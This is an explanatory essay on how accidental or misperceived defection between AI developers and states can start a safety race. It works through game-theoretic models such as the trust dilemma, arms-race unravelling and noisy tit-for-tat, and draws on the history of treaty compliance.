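# Unintentional defection and misunderstanding between AI developers as sources of race risk

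## What is unintentional defection, and how does it differ from deliberate corner-cutting?

In an AI race, companies or states benefit from being first to build a powerful AI system and can move faster by spending less on safety. They may still share a standard of caution that they have signed or simply expect of each other. A developer cooperates when it keeps to that standard, expecting the others to do the same, and defects when it falls below it. People usually think of defection as deliberate corner-cutting, in which a company knowingly falls below the standard to get ahead. In unintentional defection, the company falls below it by mistake, because it did not know how dangerous its own system was, read an unclear rule differently from its rivals, or failed to carry out what it had decided to do.

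Rivals see that a developer has fallen short, but not why. A competitor that learns of a skipped safety test may conclude that its rival is racing and skip its own test, so two developers who both wanted to be careful push each other to hurry. This can happen even when neither has fallen short, if one has a misperception, meaning a false belief about what the other is doing, can do or intends.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes developers as cooperating when they take precautions, not when they stop competing. Two firms can compete for the same customers and both test their products properly.

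### Why developers might race

The idea of unintentional defection in AI comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time. Their explanation of why companies race starts with the time and money that careful development takes for testing, for research into social effects, and sometimes for holding a product back. A company can accept this unless being first is worth a great deal, which it may be. The first company can patent or hide its methods, keep customers who would find it costly to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers.

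Suppose that first place is worth more than second and second more than third. One firm cuts its safety budget, speeds up and climbs the ranking. The others drop, which gives them a reason to cut their budgets too. Once every firm has done so, the ranking is roughly what it would have been if nobody had cut anything, but their systems are riskier. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth having.

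Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom like this. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability law and customers already make drug companies pay for safety failures. AI companies faced little of this pressure in 2019. The argument also depends on a first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit may not exist, since latecomers can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

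Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) discusses competing companies' calls for caution and why their incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. Game theory has models for two different reasons a company might want restraint and race anyway. The company may want everyone to slow down but plan to speed ahead if the others slow down, or it may be willing to slow down but doubt that the others will.

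### Two games

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each decide whether to keep to a shared safety standard. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is Alder's payoff and the second is Birch's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alder cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
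| Alder defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch cooperates, Alder gets 4 by defecting rather than 3 by cooperating, and if Birch defects, Alder gets 1 rather than 0. Alder therefore defects whatever it expects Birch to do. Birch reasons the same way, so they get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by cooperating.

Swapping the 3s and the 4s produces a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

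| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alder cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alder defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A firm now does worse by exploiting a careful rival than by being careful too, perhaps because a disaster with a rushed system would ruin both firms. Alder wants to cooperate if Birch will and to defect if Birch will not. The two stable outcomes are mutual caution and mutual racing. Which one the firms reach depends on whether each is confident enough in the other to meet its trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival cooperating at which cooperation is worthwhile.

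In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a false belief about Birch changes nothing, because Alder was going to defect anyway, but in the trust dilemma it is enough to turn two cautious firms into racers. Mistakes can also matter in the prisoner's dilemma if the firms play repeatedly, because the threat of retaliation makes defecting less attractive. The repeated game can then come to resemble a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues note.

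Theorists disagree about which one fits AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, then disputes it, arguing that racing also raises the racer's own risks and makes rivals more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, goes further and classes a race between the United States and China to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a trust dilemma. It starts from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has grounds to attack before it arrives, a loss of control over it would be catastrophic, and whoever controls it at home could overturn the constitution. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build it, provided it believes the other will hold back.

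That conclusion depends on how large one thinks the dangers are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states whose choices depend on the harm from losing control, the gap between leader and follower, the advantage of winning, and the uncertainty over whether anyone can build the technology. When the harm is low and the rivals are close, both race. When the harm is higher, they face a trust dilemma, and when it is higher still, both pause without needing to trust each other. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the follower gambles on overtaking it. States respond to the harm they perceive, which may differ from the actual harm.

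An experimental game shows how a developer's perception of its own risk can affect whether it sees any benefit in mutual safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each in a round, while two safe players earn 1 each. If only one plays unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6. On these payoffs alone, there is no dilemma because both players prefer mutual unsafe play to mutual safety, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a private risk over the course of the race. Once that risk can exceed about 13 per cent, mutual safety has the higher expected total. A developer that put its own risk at 5 per cent when it was really 20 would therefore wrongly think it had nothing to gain from a mutual safety agreement.

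### The 2019 model and what it leaves out

Askell and colleagues define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defection as failing to do so. Each company assigns a value to each of the four possible outcomes, estimates the probability that the other will cooperate, and chooses the move with the higher expected value. Cooperation is more attractive when a company trusts the other more, and when it expects to gain more from mutual caution, lose less by being cautious alone, gain less by exploiting a cautious rival, and lose more if both defect.

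The paper lists three simplifications in its model. The model allows only two moves, although real cooperation comes in degrees. It also assumes that companies decide whether to cooperate or defect, but in practice a company might not foresee the consequences of spending very little on safety and "may therefore defect without intending to." Finally, it assumes that each company perfectly understands what the other does and says. If an agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, and so nothing definite for the other side to respond to.

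The definition of defection refers only to the level of investment, so it includes a company that falls short by accident. The calculation excludes such a company because it assumes an agent that compares expected values and always takes the best option. But the paper gives a reason to expect mistakes. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and even technical experts may find it extremely difficult to measure a system's safety, so an overconfident company may neglect important precautions. Askell and colleagues leave a more realistic model for later work.

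Both hypothetical cases in OpenAI's summary of the paper involve deliberate corner-cutting. In one, a company rushes out an image-recognition model that it knows its engineers have not tested adequately. In the other, a maker of drone software ships a feature meant to explain the system's decisions, knowing that the explanations are misleading. If each company sincerely believed its product was sound, the same releases would be unintentional defections. The public would face the same danger, and a competitor might well see no difference from outside.

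### Five kinds of error

Suppose Alder and Birch have agreed to test every new model for dangerous hacking skills and to hold back any model that scores above a set mark. Even if both want the agreement to work, it can go wrong in at least five ways.

1. Ignorance of one's own risks. Alder runs the tests, the model scores low, and Alder releases it. The testers had used clumsy instructions, and within a month outsiders coax far stronger hacking out of the same model.
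2. Failure of execution. Alder's managers order the full tests. An engineer sets the release software wrongly, and a later version that nobody has tested goes out to customers.
3. An ambiguous rule. Alder retrains an old model on fresh data and regards the result as an update. Birch regards it as a new model, which Alder should have tested.
4. Misreading a rival's conduct. Alder ends its contract with an outside testing firm because it has hired its own team. Birch hears about the contract, does not hear about the team, and concludes that Alder has stopped testing.
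5. Misjudging a rival's capabilities or intentions. Birch believes a rumour that Alder is three months from a decisive breakthrough and will drop the agreement to get there. Alder is two years away and has no such plan.

In the cases of ignorance and failed execution, Alder defects by falling below the standard without deciding to. When the rule is ambiguous, Alder has defected on Birch's reading but not on its own, and there may be no fact that settles which reading is right. In the last two cases, Birch has misunderstood something but nobody has defected yet, and the danger is in how Birch responds. If it shortens its own tests, it defects intentionally, though because of a mistaken belief. Theorists of repeated games use "noise" for both mistakes in carrying out a move and mistakes in observing one.

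Lines can be vague in practice as well as in invented agreements. Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that the two companies have begun to publish speedometer-like data about their models but disagree about the unit of measurement and the threshold at which to brake. Two companies in that position could each respect their own limit and still look reckless by the other's.

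Ignorance can also be partly deliberate. A company may fund little testing because any test might cause a delay, and so choose to remain unaware of its risks. This falls between missing a risk despite thorough testing, which is a mistake, and knowingly releasing an inadequately tested product, which is deliberate corner-cutting. Competitive pressure rewards companies for avoiding tests in this way, so a race should produce more apparent mistakes than carelessness alone would.

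### Do parties usually break agreements on purpose?

Scholars of international treaties have debated this question for decades. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states seldom violate treaties deliberately. They traced most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, limited capacity to comply, and the time that large changes take. They treated these causes as defences too, as a lawyer would, and a defence counts only if the party acted in good faith. A company that deliberately avoids finding out whether it is in breach would fail the same test.

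Their best example of ambiguity is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. It required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the national territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union tested this vague rule by building some of its Pechora-type radars as much as 400 kilometres inside the border, which was arguably still the edge. The United States did not react, and some observers thought that this encouraged the Soviet Union to put the next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government eventually acknowledged that the Krasnoyarsk radar breached the treaty.

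The United States offers a clearer example of good faith that a rival could not see. When the Reagan administration was testing parts of a space-based missile defence, a special legal unit checked each test against detailed internal rules meant to keep it within the treaty. Chayes and Chayes describe the unit as conscientious. But the rules were secret, and outsiders often could not see the features that made a test lawful. Chayes and Chayes add that the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

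Limited capacity explains more mundane failures. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, only about half the member states had fully met their duty to report their consumption of the chemicals it covered. Most of those that had not reported were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures. Time lags, the third cause, do not exactly match any of the five errors above, but a company that has promised a testing programme and is still hiring staff for it would look like a defector to anyone who checked during that period.

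Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but argue that this proves little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid ones they expect to be broken.

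On this view, an agreement should be measured by its depth, meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. The first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, largely froze missile launchers at existing numbers. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. Parties are more tempted to break deeper agreements, so those agreements need stiffer penalties. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without an agreement. To sustain a 5 per cent reduction, each need only threaten to suspend the deal for two periods after a breach. Even a threat to suspend it for ever cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent.

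When an agreement did require a lot of its members, Downs and colleagues found deliberate cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out at nearly 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Downs and colleagues grant that some disputes about the treaty were honest, because it never defined "naval base" or "fortification", but those undefined terms don't explain the excess tonnage.

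Neither side estimates how often governments breach agreements deliberately. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that a general tendency to comply is an assumption nobody can verify, and Downs and colleagues present their cases as counterexamples, not as typical. Both sides also cite the same success as evidence. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with poor results. In 1978 they switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new tankers, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes point out that an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks, while Downs and colleagues note that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner some $20,000 a day. The explanations fit together, since a port can hardly detain a ship for a breach that nobody can detect.

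By the argument about depth, an AI company that breaks a promise to publish a safety policy has probably been careless, because the promise requires little of it. Downs and colleagues would expect cheating on a much more demanding promise, such as holding back a finished model for six months while a rival catches up. But keeping that promise also depends on difficult judgements about danger, under rules that are hard to word precisely, so honest error should be common too. A rival would therefore have the most reason to suspect bad faith in cases where an innocent explanation was also quite likely.

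## How can a false belief start a race that neither side wants?

How much a developer can distrust its rival and still keep to a shared standard depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Askell and colleagues label the four possible payoffs: *a* for cooperating with a rival that also cooperates, *b* for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting alone, and *d* for mutual defection. Rearranging their expected-value rule gives the exact level of trust above which cooperating is the better choice.

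### Working out the threshold

Take Alder and Birch in a trust dilemma again, but make mutual racing slightly less bad than before, worth 2 instead of 1. These are Alder's payoffs:

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alder cooperates | *a* = 4 | *b* = 0 |
| Alder defects | *c* = 3 | *d* = 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that Alder gives to Birch cooperating. On average, cooperating brings Alder *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and defecting brings *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Cooperating is better when

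*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*)

The left side is what Alder gains by matching a careful Birch, multiplied by the chance that Birch is careful. The right side is what Alder loses by staying careful while Birch races, multiplied by the chance that Birch races. As long as *a* is larger than *c*, and *d* larger than *b*, this is the same as

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds.

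Now suppose that Birch really has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating. If Alder knew this, it would expect 3.2 from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting, so it would keep to the standard. But Alder has heard a rumour that Birch is cutting its tests, and puts the chance at 60 per cent. It now expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it defects. Alder still likes mutual caution best, and Birch would probably have been careful. Alder defects only because its estimate is 20 percentage points too low. The same error would be harmless if the true chance were 95 per cent and Alder put it at 75, which is still above the threshold for cooperating.

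If Birch notices that Alder trusts it less, Birch has reason to trust Alder less in return. Askell and colleagues describe this as a vicious cycle.

Changing the payoffs can rescue cooperation even if Alder's false belief remains. Suppose customers will pay extra for a well-tested product, so that a developer that is careful alone gets 1 instead of 0. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or one half, and Alder's mistaken 60 per cent is now enough. In this example, a one-point change to any other payoff (raising *a* to 5, lowering *c* to 2 or lowering *d* to 1) also brings the threshold down to one half. Askell and colleagues point out that liability law and regulation also affect these payoffs, for instance by fining a company that gets ahead through neglect.

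In a prisoner's dilemma, *c* is larger than *a*, so whatever Alder believes about Birch, the left side of the first inequality is zero or negative and the right side is at least zero. Alder would therefore defect even if it trusted Birch completely.

But Alder can also be wrong about the payoffs, and so about which game it is in. If it thinks racing alone would bring it 5 when the true figure is 3, it will act as though it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues note that correcting beliefs can solve this kind of problem. The misconceptions they would correct include the beliefs that developers can safely ignore safety and security risks and that developers' interests conflict more than they do. They also describe how a company that underrates the danger of its own systems will be more tempted to defect, which gives a cautious competitor that knows this good reason to trust it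 less.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Alder might know that Birch would like both of them to be careful and still expect Birch to race, because Alder thinks Birch distrusts it. Birch might be thinking the same about Alder. Thomas Schelling, an economist who became a leading nuclear strategist, made this problem central to the study of conflict. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) wrote that strategy concerns partners who distrust each other as well as enemies who dislike each other. Schelling (1958) had already asked, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, whether each side's fear of what the other fears could multiply a small chance of attack into a large one, even if both sides calculate rationally.

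In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) summarise one of Schelling's models, in which either side might attack inadvertently after a false alarm. Each side knows this about the other, which makes it more willing to attack. The same reasoning applies to unintentional defection. When Alder estimates the chance that Birch will meet the standard, it has to allow for mistakes as well as cheating. If there is a 90 per cent chance that Birch intends to comply and a 70 per cent chance that its engineering is good enough, and the two are independent, the chance that it meets the standard is only 63 per cent. That is below Alder's threshold of two thirds, so Alder would defect because of the risk that Birch will make a mistake.

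International relations scholars study such fears as part of the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and prompt it to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed this idea into what he called the spiral model, in which two states that both want peace arm out of fear, each takes the other's weapons as a sign of hostility, and each arms further. Under the rival deterrence model, wars happen because nobody has made the consequences of aggression severe enough. Baliga and Sjöström explain that during the Cold War, people who believed in the spiral model wanted the United States to reassure the Soviet Union, while those who believed in deterrence wanted it to be tough.

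Misjudging a rival's motives does harm, because a threat makes a frightened rival more frightened and a concession may give an aggressor an opportunity. Britain discovered the danger of concessions after its 1935 naval agreement with Germany, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. British leaders knew they could not easily judge Hitler's military strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. According to Baliga and Sjöström, he was signing treaties he did not intend to respect.

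False beliefs can also undermine deterrence. A threat works only if the other side believes that the punishment would hurt and is likely to come. Jervis argues in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can fail when the two sides disagree about how much the punishment would hurt or how likely it is.

A rival in a spiral has trust-dilemma payoffs but trust below the threshold, so reassurance can change what it does. An aggressor has a *c* larger than its *a*, and only a change in its payoffs will stop it. A state often cannot tell which of the two it faces. Andrew Kydd modeled this uncertainty in 1997, with "greedy" states that want war and "security seekers" that want peace. Following Kydd's later work, Askell and colleagues define trust as confidence that others will return one's cooperation. A state that wants peace can therefore be right to withhold trust if enough of the states it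 might be facing are greedy.

If every state is either greedy or a security seeker, a few greedy states do little harm. Suppose 5 per cent are greedy and every security seeker has a threshold of two thirds. A security seeker that expects all other security seekers to cooperate has a 95 per cent chance of meeting a cooperator, which is well above its threshold.

### How a few committed racers unravel restraint

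Baliga and Sjöström showed that this result can fail when the peaceful states differ from one another. In their model, two governments simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Whatever its cost, each would rather build than be unarmed when the other side builds. Nearly every government would prefer that neither side build, but a few have costs so low that they build whatever they expect the other side to do.

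If being the only one armed brings almost no advantage, a government builds when the chance of its rival building exceeds its own cost divided by the loss from being left unarmed. With a cost of 30 and a loss of 100, it builds if that chance is above 30 per cent, so its trust threshold, the confidence it needs that the rival won't build, is 70 per cent. Governments with lower costs have higher thresholds. Those with costs near zero will build at the slightest risk, and because a rival might be one of them, governments with slightly higher costs have a reason to build too.

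The same thing can happen among AI developers. Suppose each developer faces a rival drawn at random from a population in which 10 per cent defect whatever they expect their rival to do. The other 90 per cent have trust-dilemma payoffs, with thresholds spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Every developer knows these proportions but doesn't know its rival's threshold.

| Chance of a rival cooperating | Share of willing developers who find this enough | Share of all developers who would then cooperate |
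|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 72% | 44% | 40% |
| 40% | none | 0% |

At the start, each developer assumes that every rival able to cooperate will do so, which puts the chance that a given rival cooperates at 90 per cent. But a fifth of the willing developers have a threshold above that, meaning they need a higher chance before they will cooperate, so they would defect. This lowers the chance to 72 per cent. Fewer than half of the willing developers find that sufficient, so the chance falls to 40 per cent, which is below everyone's threshold. A developer can reason through these steps in an afternoon, so all of them can decide to race before anyone has skipped a test.

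Cooperation still collapses when committed defectors are rarer, but it takes more steps. If they are 1 per cent of the population, cooperation falls from 99 per cent to 97, 93, 85, 70 and 40, and then to zero. Baliga and Sjöström prove the general result under what they call the multiplier condition. For every possible cost of arming, the share of governments with a lower cost must be at least as large as the risk of the other side arming that a government with that cost will accept. When this holds, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however few governments are committed to arming, as long as some are.

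The unravelling stops if too few developers would defect in response to a small fall in expected cooperation. If the thresholds in the example had ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, a 90 per cent chance of cooperation would have satisfied everyone willing to cooperate, and only the committed defectors would have raced. In that population, a false belief really can start the race. Suppose everyone mistakenly thinks that 20 per cent are committed defectors, and knows that the others think so too. They start by expecting 80 per cent to cooperate, which is enough for only three quarters of the willing developers. The estimate then falls to 60 per cent, 20 per cent and finally zero, so overestimating the share of committed defectors by 10 points leads all the other developers to race.

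In Baliga and Sjöström's own model, by contrast, neither government holds a false belief of this sort. Both know the odds and reason correctly from them. Jervis had argued that spirals happen partly because states do not understand them, but Baliga and Sjöström show that states which understand spirals perfectly can still end up in one. The governments do not know each other's preferences, and the unravelling requires wide uncertainty about them on both sides. It cannot begin if everyone knows what one of the two governments wants, or if nearly all the possible costs lie close to one known value. Whether AI developers are that uncertain about one another is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

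### Which game is an AI race?

All of this matters for AI only if developers or states are, or could be, in a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their analysis, a state would defect if its confidence in its rival fell below a critical level. That level is always short of certainty, and it is lower the more the state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. Methods of checking on a rival could therefore be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

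Their payoff table needs a correction before it supports this. As printed, a state that holds back alone gets 2 while the state that races gets 0. Since mutual racing is worth 1, holding back would be best whatever the rival did, and trust would not matter. The text describes a different game, in which a state should race if its rival does. Swapping the 2 and the 0 produces that game. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 1 / (8 + 1), or one in nine, so only a state that was almost sure of betrayal would race. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth 10 in the table, and the payoffs are only illustrative.

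In another of the paper's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous. A government concerned only with its survival would build. But if the true chance of China going ahead were 5 per cent, building would double the risk of disaster, from 5 to 10 per cent.

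Katzke and Futerman add that rational states might need little checking of each other, since each would see that the other had no reason to defect. To see this, each state would have to know that the other prefers mutual restraint, and roughly how strongly. Rationality alone is not enough, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where fully rational governments may still be certain to race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, allows for both games. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to finish first, but if either accelerates, the technology becomes more dangerous for both.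 The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone is greater than this shared harm, and in a coordination game with the structure of a trust dilemma when the harm is greater.

With these payoffs, the trust a country needs before it will hold back equals the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared cost. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 more than finishing second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 per cent. The gain is then 20. The trust threshold is 50 per cent if the shared cost is 40, and 80 per cent if it is 25. If the cost is 15, no amount of trust is enough. A government that put the cost at 15 when it was really 40 would accelerate even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back.

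Correcting beliefs about the danger could therefore do more than correcting beliefs about the rival, and would sometimes have to come first. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the benefits and dangers the same way, but acknowledge that differing perceptions would change the game. They argue that cooperation needs common knowledge of the risks, so that each government knows them and knows that the other does too. A private briefing that alarmed US leaders but not Chinese leaders would not meet this requirement.

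In their 2026 moratorium model, Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both race if the perceived harm of a catastrophe is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and both pause if it is above about 8.9 times. Trust affects the outcome only between those two figures, where the states face a trust dilemma.

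Within that range, the trust a state needs falls quickly as the cost rises. By the same formulas, a state that puts the cost at twice the value of a safe win needs to be about 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause, while one that puts it at three times the value needs to be only 48 per cent sure. A government with a poor opinion of its rival might therefore still pause if it took the danger seriously enough. Doubling the states' uncertainty about the technology, as measured by the model's uncertainty parameter, lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a government that wrongly believes it knows what it takes to build superintelligence is more likely to race.

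Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as a fact that both states share, and leave differing beliefs about it to later work. They argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing warnings signed by prominent researchers, opinion polls, and the 28 countries that acknowledged catastrophic risks in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not how governments weigh their worry against the prize, and the model's boundaries depend on that weighing.

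Tan reaches a more pessimistic result in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan assumes the race is already under way and asks at what point a developer would rather deploy AGI than let its rival do so. A disaster from an unsafe system would harm the leader and the follower equally, so that harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following.

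Suppose that deploying a system costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The follower's expected loss is 500. The leader has the same expected loss from disaster and also pays the 10, but has a 50 per cent chance of winning the prize. Leading is therefore better than following once the prize is worth more than 20, even though deploying is worse than no one deploying until the prize is worth 1,020. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the upper value to 2,020 but leaves the lower one at 20, so convincing both developers that a disaster would be twice as bad would not delay either of them.

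This result is compatible with Abraham and colleagues' finding that a greater shared cost makes cooperation easier, because the cost cancels out in their model too once the rival is certain to accelerate. The cost matters in their model when a country can compare accelerating with an outcome in which neither country does. Tan's developers compare only leading and following, and don't consider the possibility that both hold back. In the terms of the trust dilemma, *p* is already zero, and at zero trust everybody races. Tan shows that alarm about the danger can do little to restrain developers who are sure that someone will deploy anyway, but those developers could be wrong about what others will do.

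Tan also describes a false belief that makes things worse. Suppose each developer thinks that its own system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. Each then believes that deploying first would cut the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, which is worth 200 if a disaster means a loss of 1,000. This "saviour premium", as Tan calls it, is large enough here that each would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. They cannot both be right about whose system is safer. The premium would vanish if they learned that the two systems were equally safe, but it would double if they were persuaded that a disaster would be twice as bad. Tan finds this way of thinking in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each presented their company as a safer or more responsible alternative to some rival.

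None of these models is based on measurements of what real governments or companies think they would gain or lose, so none can establish which game is being played. The two sides may also be playing different games. If Birch thinks disaster is unlikely and the benefits of winning are enormous, it may be in a prisoner's dilemma by its own estimates while Alder is in a trust dilemma. Alder would then be right to distrust Birch, and learning more about Birch would only confirm that distrust.

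Askell and colleagues observe that any change in payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some changes that solve a stag hunt would not solve a prisoner's dilemma. This is useful to someone who has to choose a policy without knowing which game the developers are in. A large enough penalty for racing while a rival is being careful works in either game. Reassuring a developer about its rival's conduct works only if that developer would rather be careful than take advantage.

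## What happens after one accidental or misread defection?

So far, Alder and Birch have each made a single choice. Real developers release one model after another, and each can react to how its rival handled the last release. In a repeated game like this, the threat of retaliation can keep developers careful even when each release on its own is a prisoner's dilemma. But if a developer can defect by accident or have its actions misread as defection, developers will sometimes retaliate against a rival that never meant to cheat.

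The usual payoffs for studying this problem come from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s.

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alder cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alder defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Contestants submitted programs, and every program played every other one over many rounds. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, won both of Axelrod's tournaments. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the 63 programs in the second tournament and reran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63 per cent of the runs and averaged 2.88 points a round, close to the 3 that constant mutual cooperation would bring. None of those matches included misread or accidental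 moves.

### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose Alder and Birch both play tit-for-tat, and in round 2 Alder defects by mistake.

| Round | Alder | Birch | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

In round 3, Birch defects, copying Alder's mistake, while Alder copies Birch's earlier cooperation. In round 4, Alder defects and Birch cooperates, and they keep alternating. Each now averages 2.5 a round instead of 3, although both would rather cooperate and only one of them made a mistake.

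Only another mistake can end the alternation. If the developer whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by accident, both return to mutual cooperation. If the developer whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both defect and keep defecting until another mistake restarts the alternation.

Suppose Alder and Birch play a long game in which every move has the same small chance of going wrong. Each phase lasts equally long on average, because a mistake by either player ends it. A mistake during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts alternation, and a mistake during alternation is equally likely to lead to either of the other two. They therefore spend half their time alternating, split equally between rounds in which only Alder defects and rounds in which only Birch does. They spend a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is (3 +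 0 + 5 + 1) / 4, or 2.25, the same as if both tossed a coin before every move.

The error rate affects only how soon this happens. The first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average if one move in a hundred goes wrong, and after about 500 if one in a thousand does. The long-run average is 2.25 either way. Rare mistakes matter much less in a short game, because at one error in a hundred moves, two players have about an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without any.

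At least one of Axelrod's contestants seems to have foreseen the problem. Otto Borufsen's program behaved much like tit-for-tat but included ways to escape alternating and mutual defection. It came third in the original tournament, where it may have rarely needed them because the other programs were mostly cooperative. In reruns by Knight and colleagues, it won 31 per cent of the time. Knight and colleagues also found that the original field especially favoured tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries did well when noise was added.

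### Strategies that recover from mistakes

One way to recover from an accidental defection is to forgive some defections at random. A generous tit-for-tat player always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it also cooperates after some of the other side's defections. Molander analysed how generous such a player should be in 1985. In 1992, Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population in which successful strategies became more common. According to the philosopher Patrick Grim, they showed that under random error, generous tit-for-tat eventually won rather than ordinary tit-for-tat.

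Generosity has a limit, because a rival might exploit it. Suppose Birch forgives a share *g* of defections, and Alder considers defecting once on purpose and then going back to cooperating. Alder gains 2 at once, by earning 5 instead of 3. In the next round, Birch retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, in which case Alder gets 0 instead of 3. If Alder cares about the next round as much as this one, defecting does not pay as long as

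3(1 − *g*) > 2

so Birch can forgive just under one defection in three. A rival that defected in every round would average 1 + 4*g* against Birch, which is less than 3 for any *g* below one half, so the limit of one third deters that rival too.

Two players this generous take three rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, counting the round with the mistake. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, they average about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for plain tit-for-tat.

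Another repair is contrition. A contrite tit-for-tat player that has defected by mistake does not answer the other side's retaliation. In the example above, Alder would still defect by accident in round 2, and Birch would still retaliate in round 3. But in round 4 Alder would recognise that it had provoked the retaliation and would cooperate. Birch would cooperate too, because Alder did so in round 3. Each would then have exploited the other once, so neither would have come out ahead.

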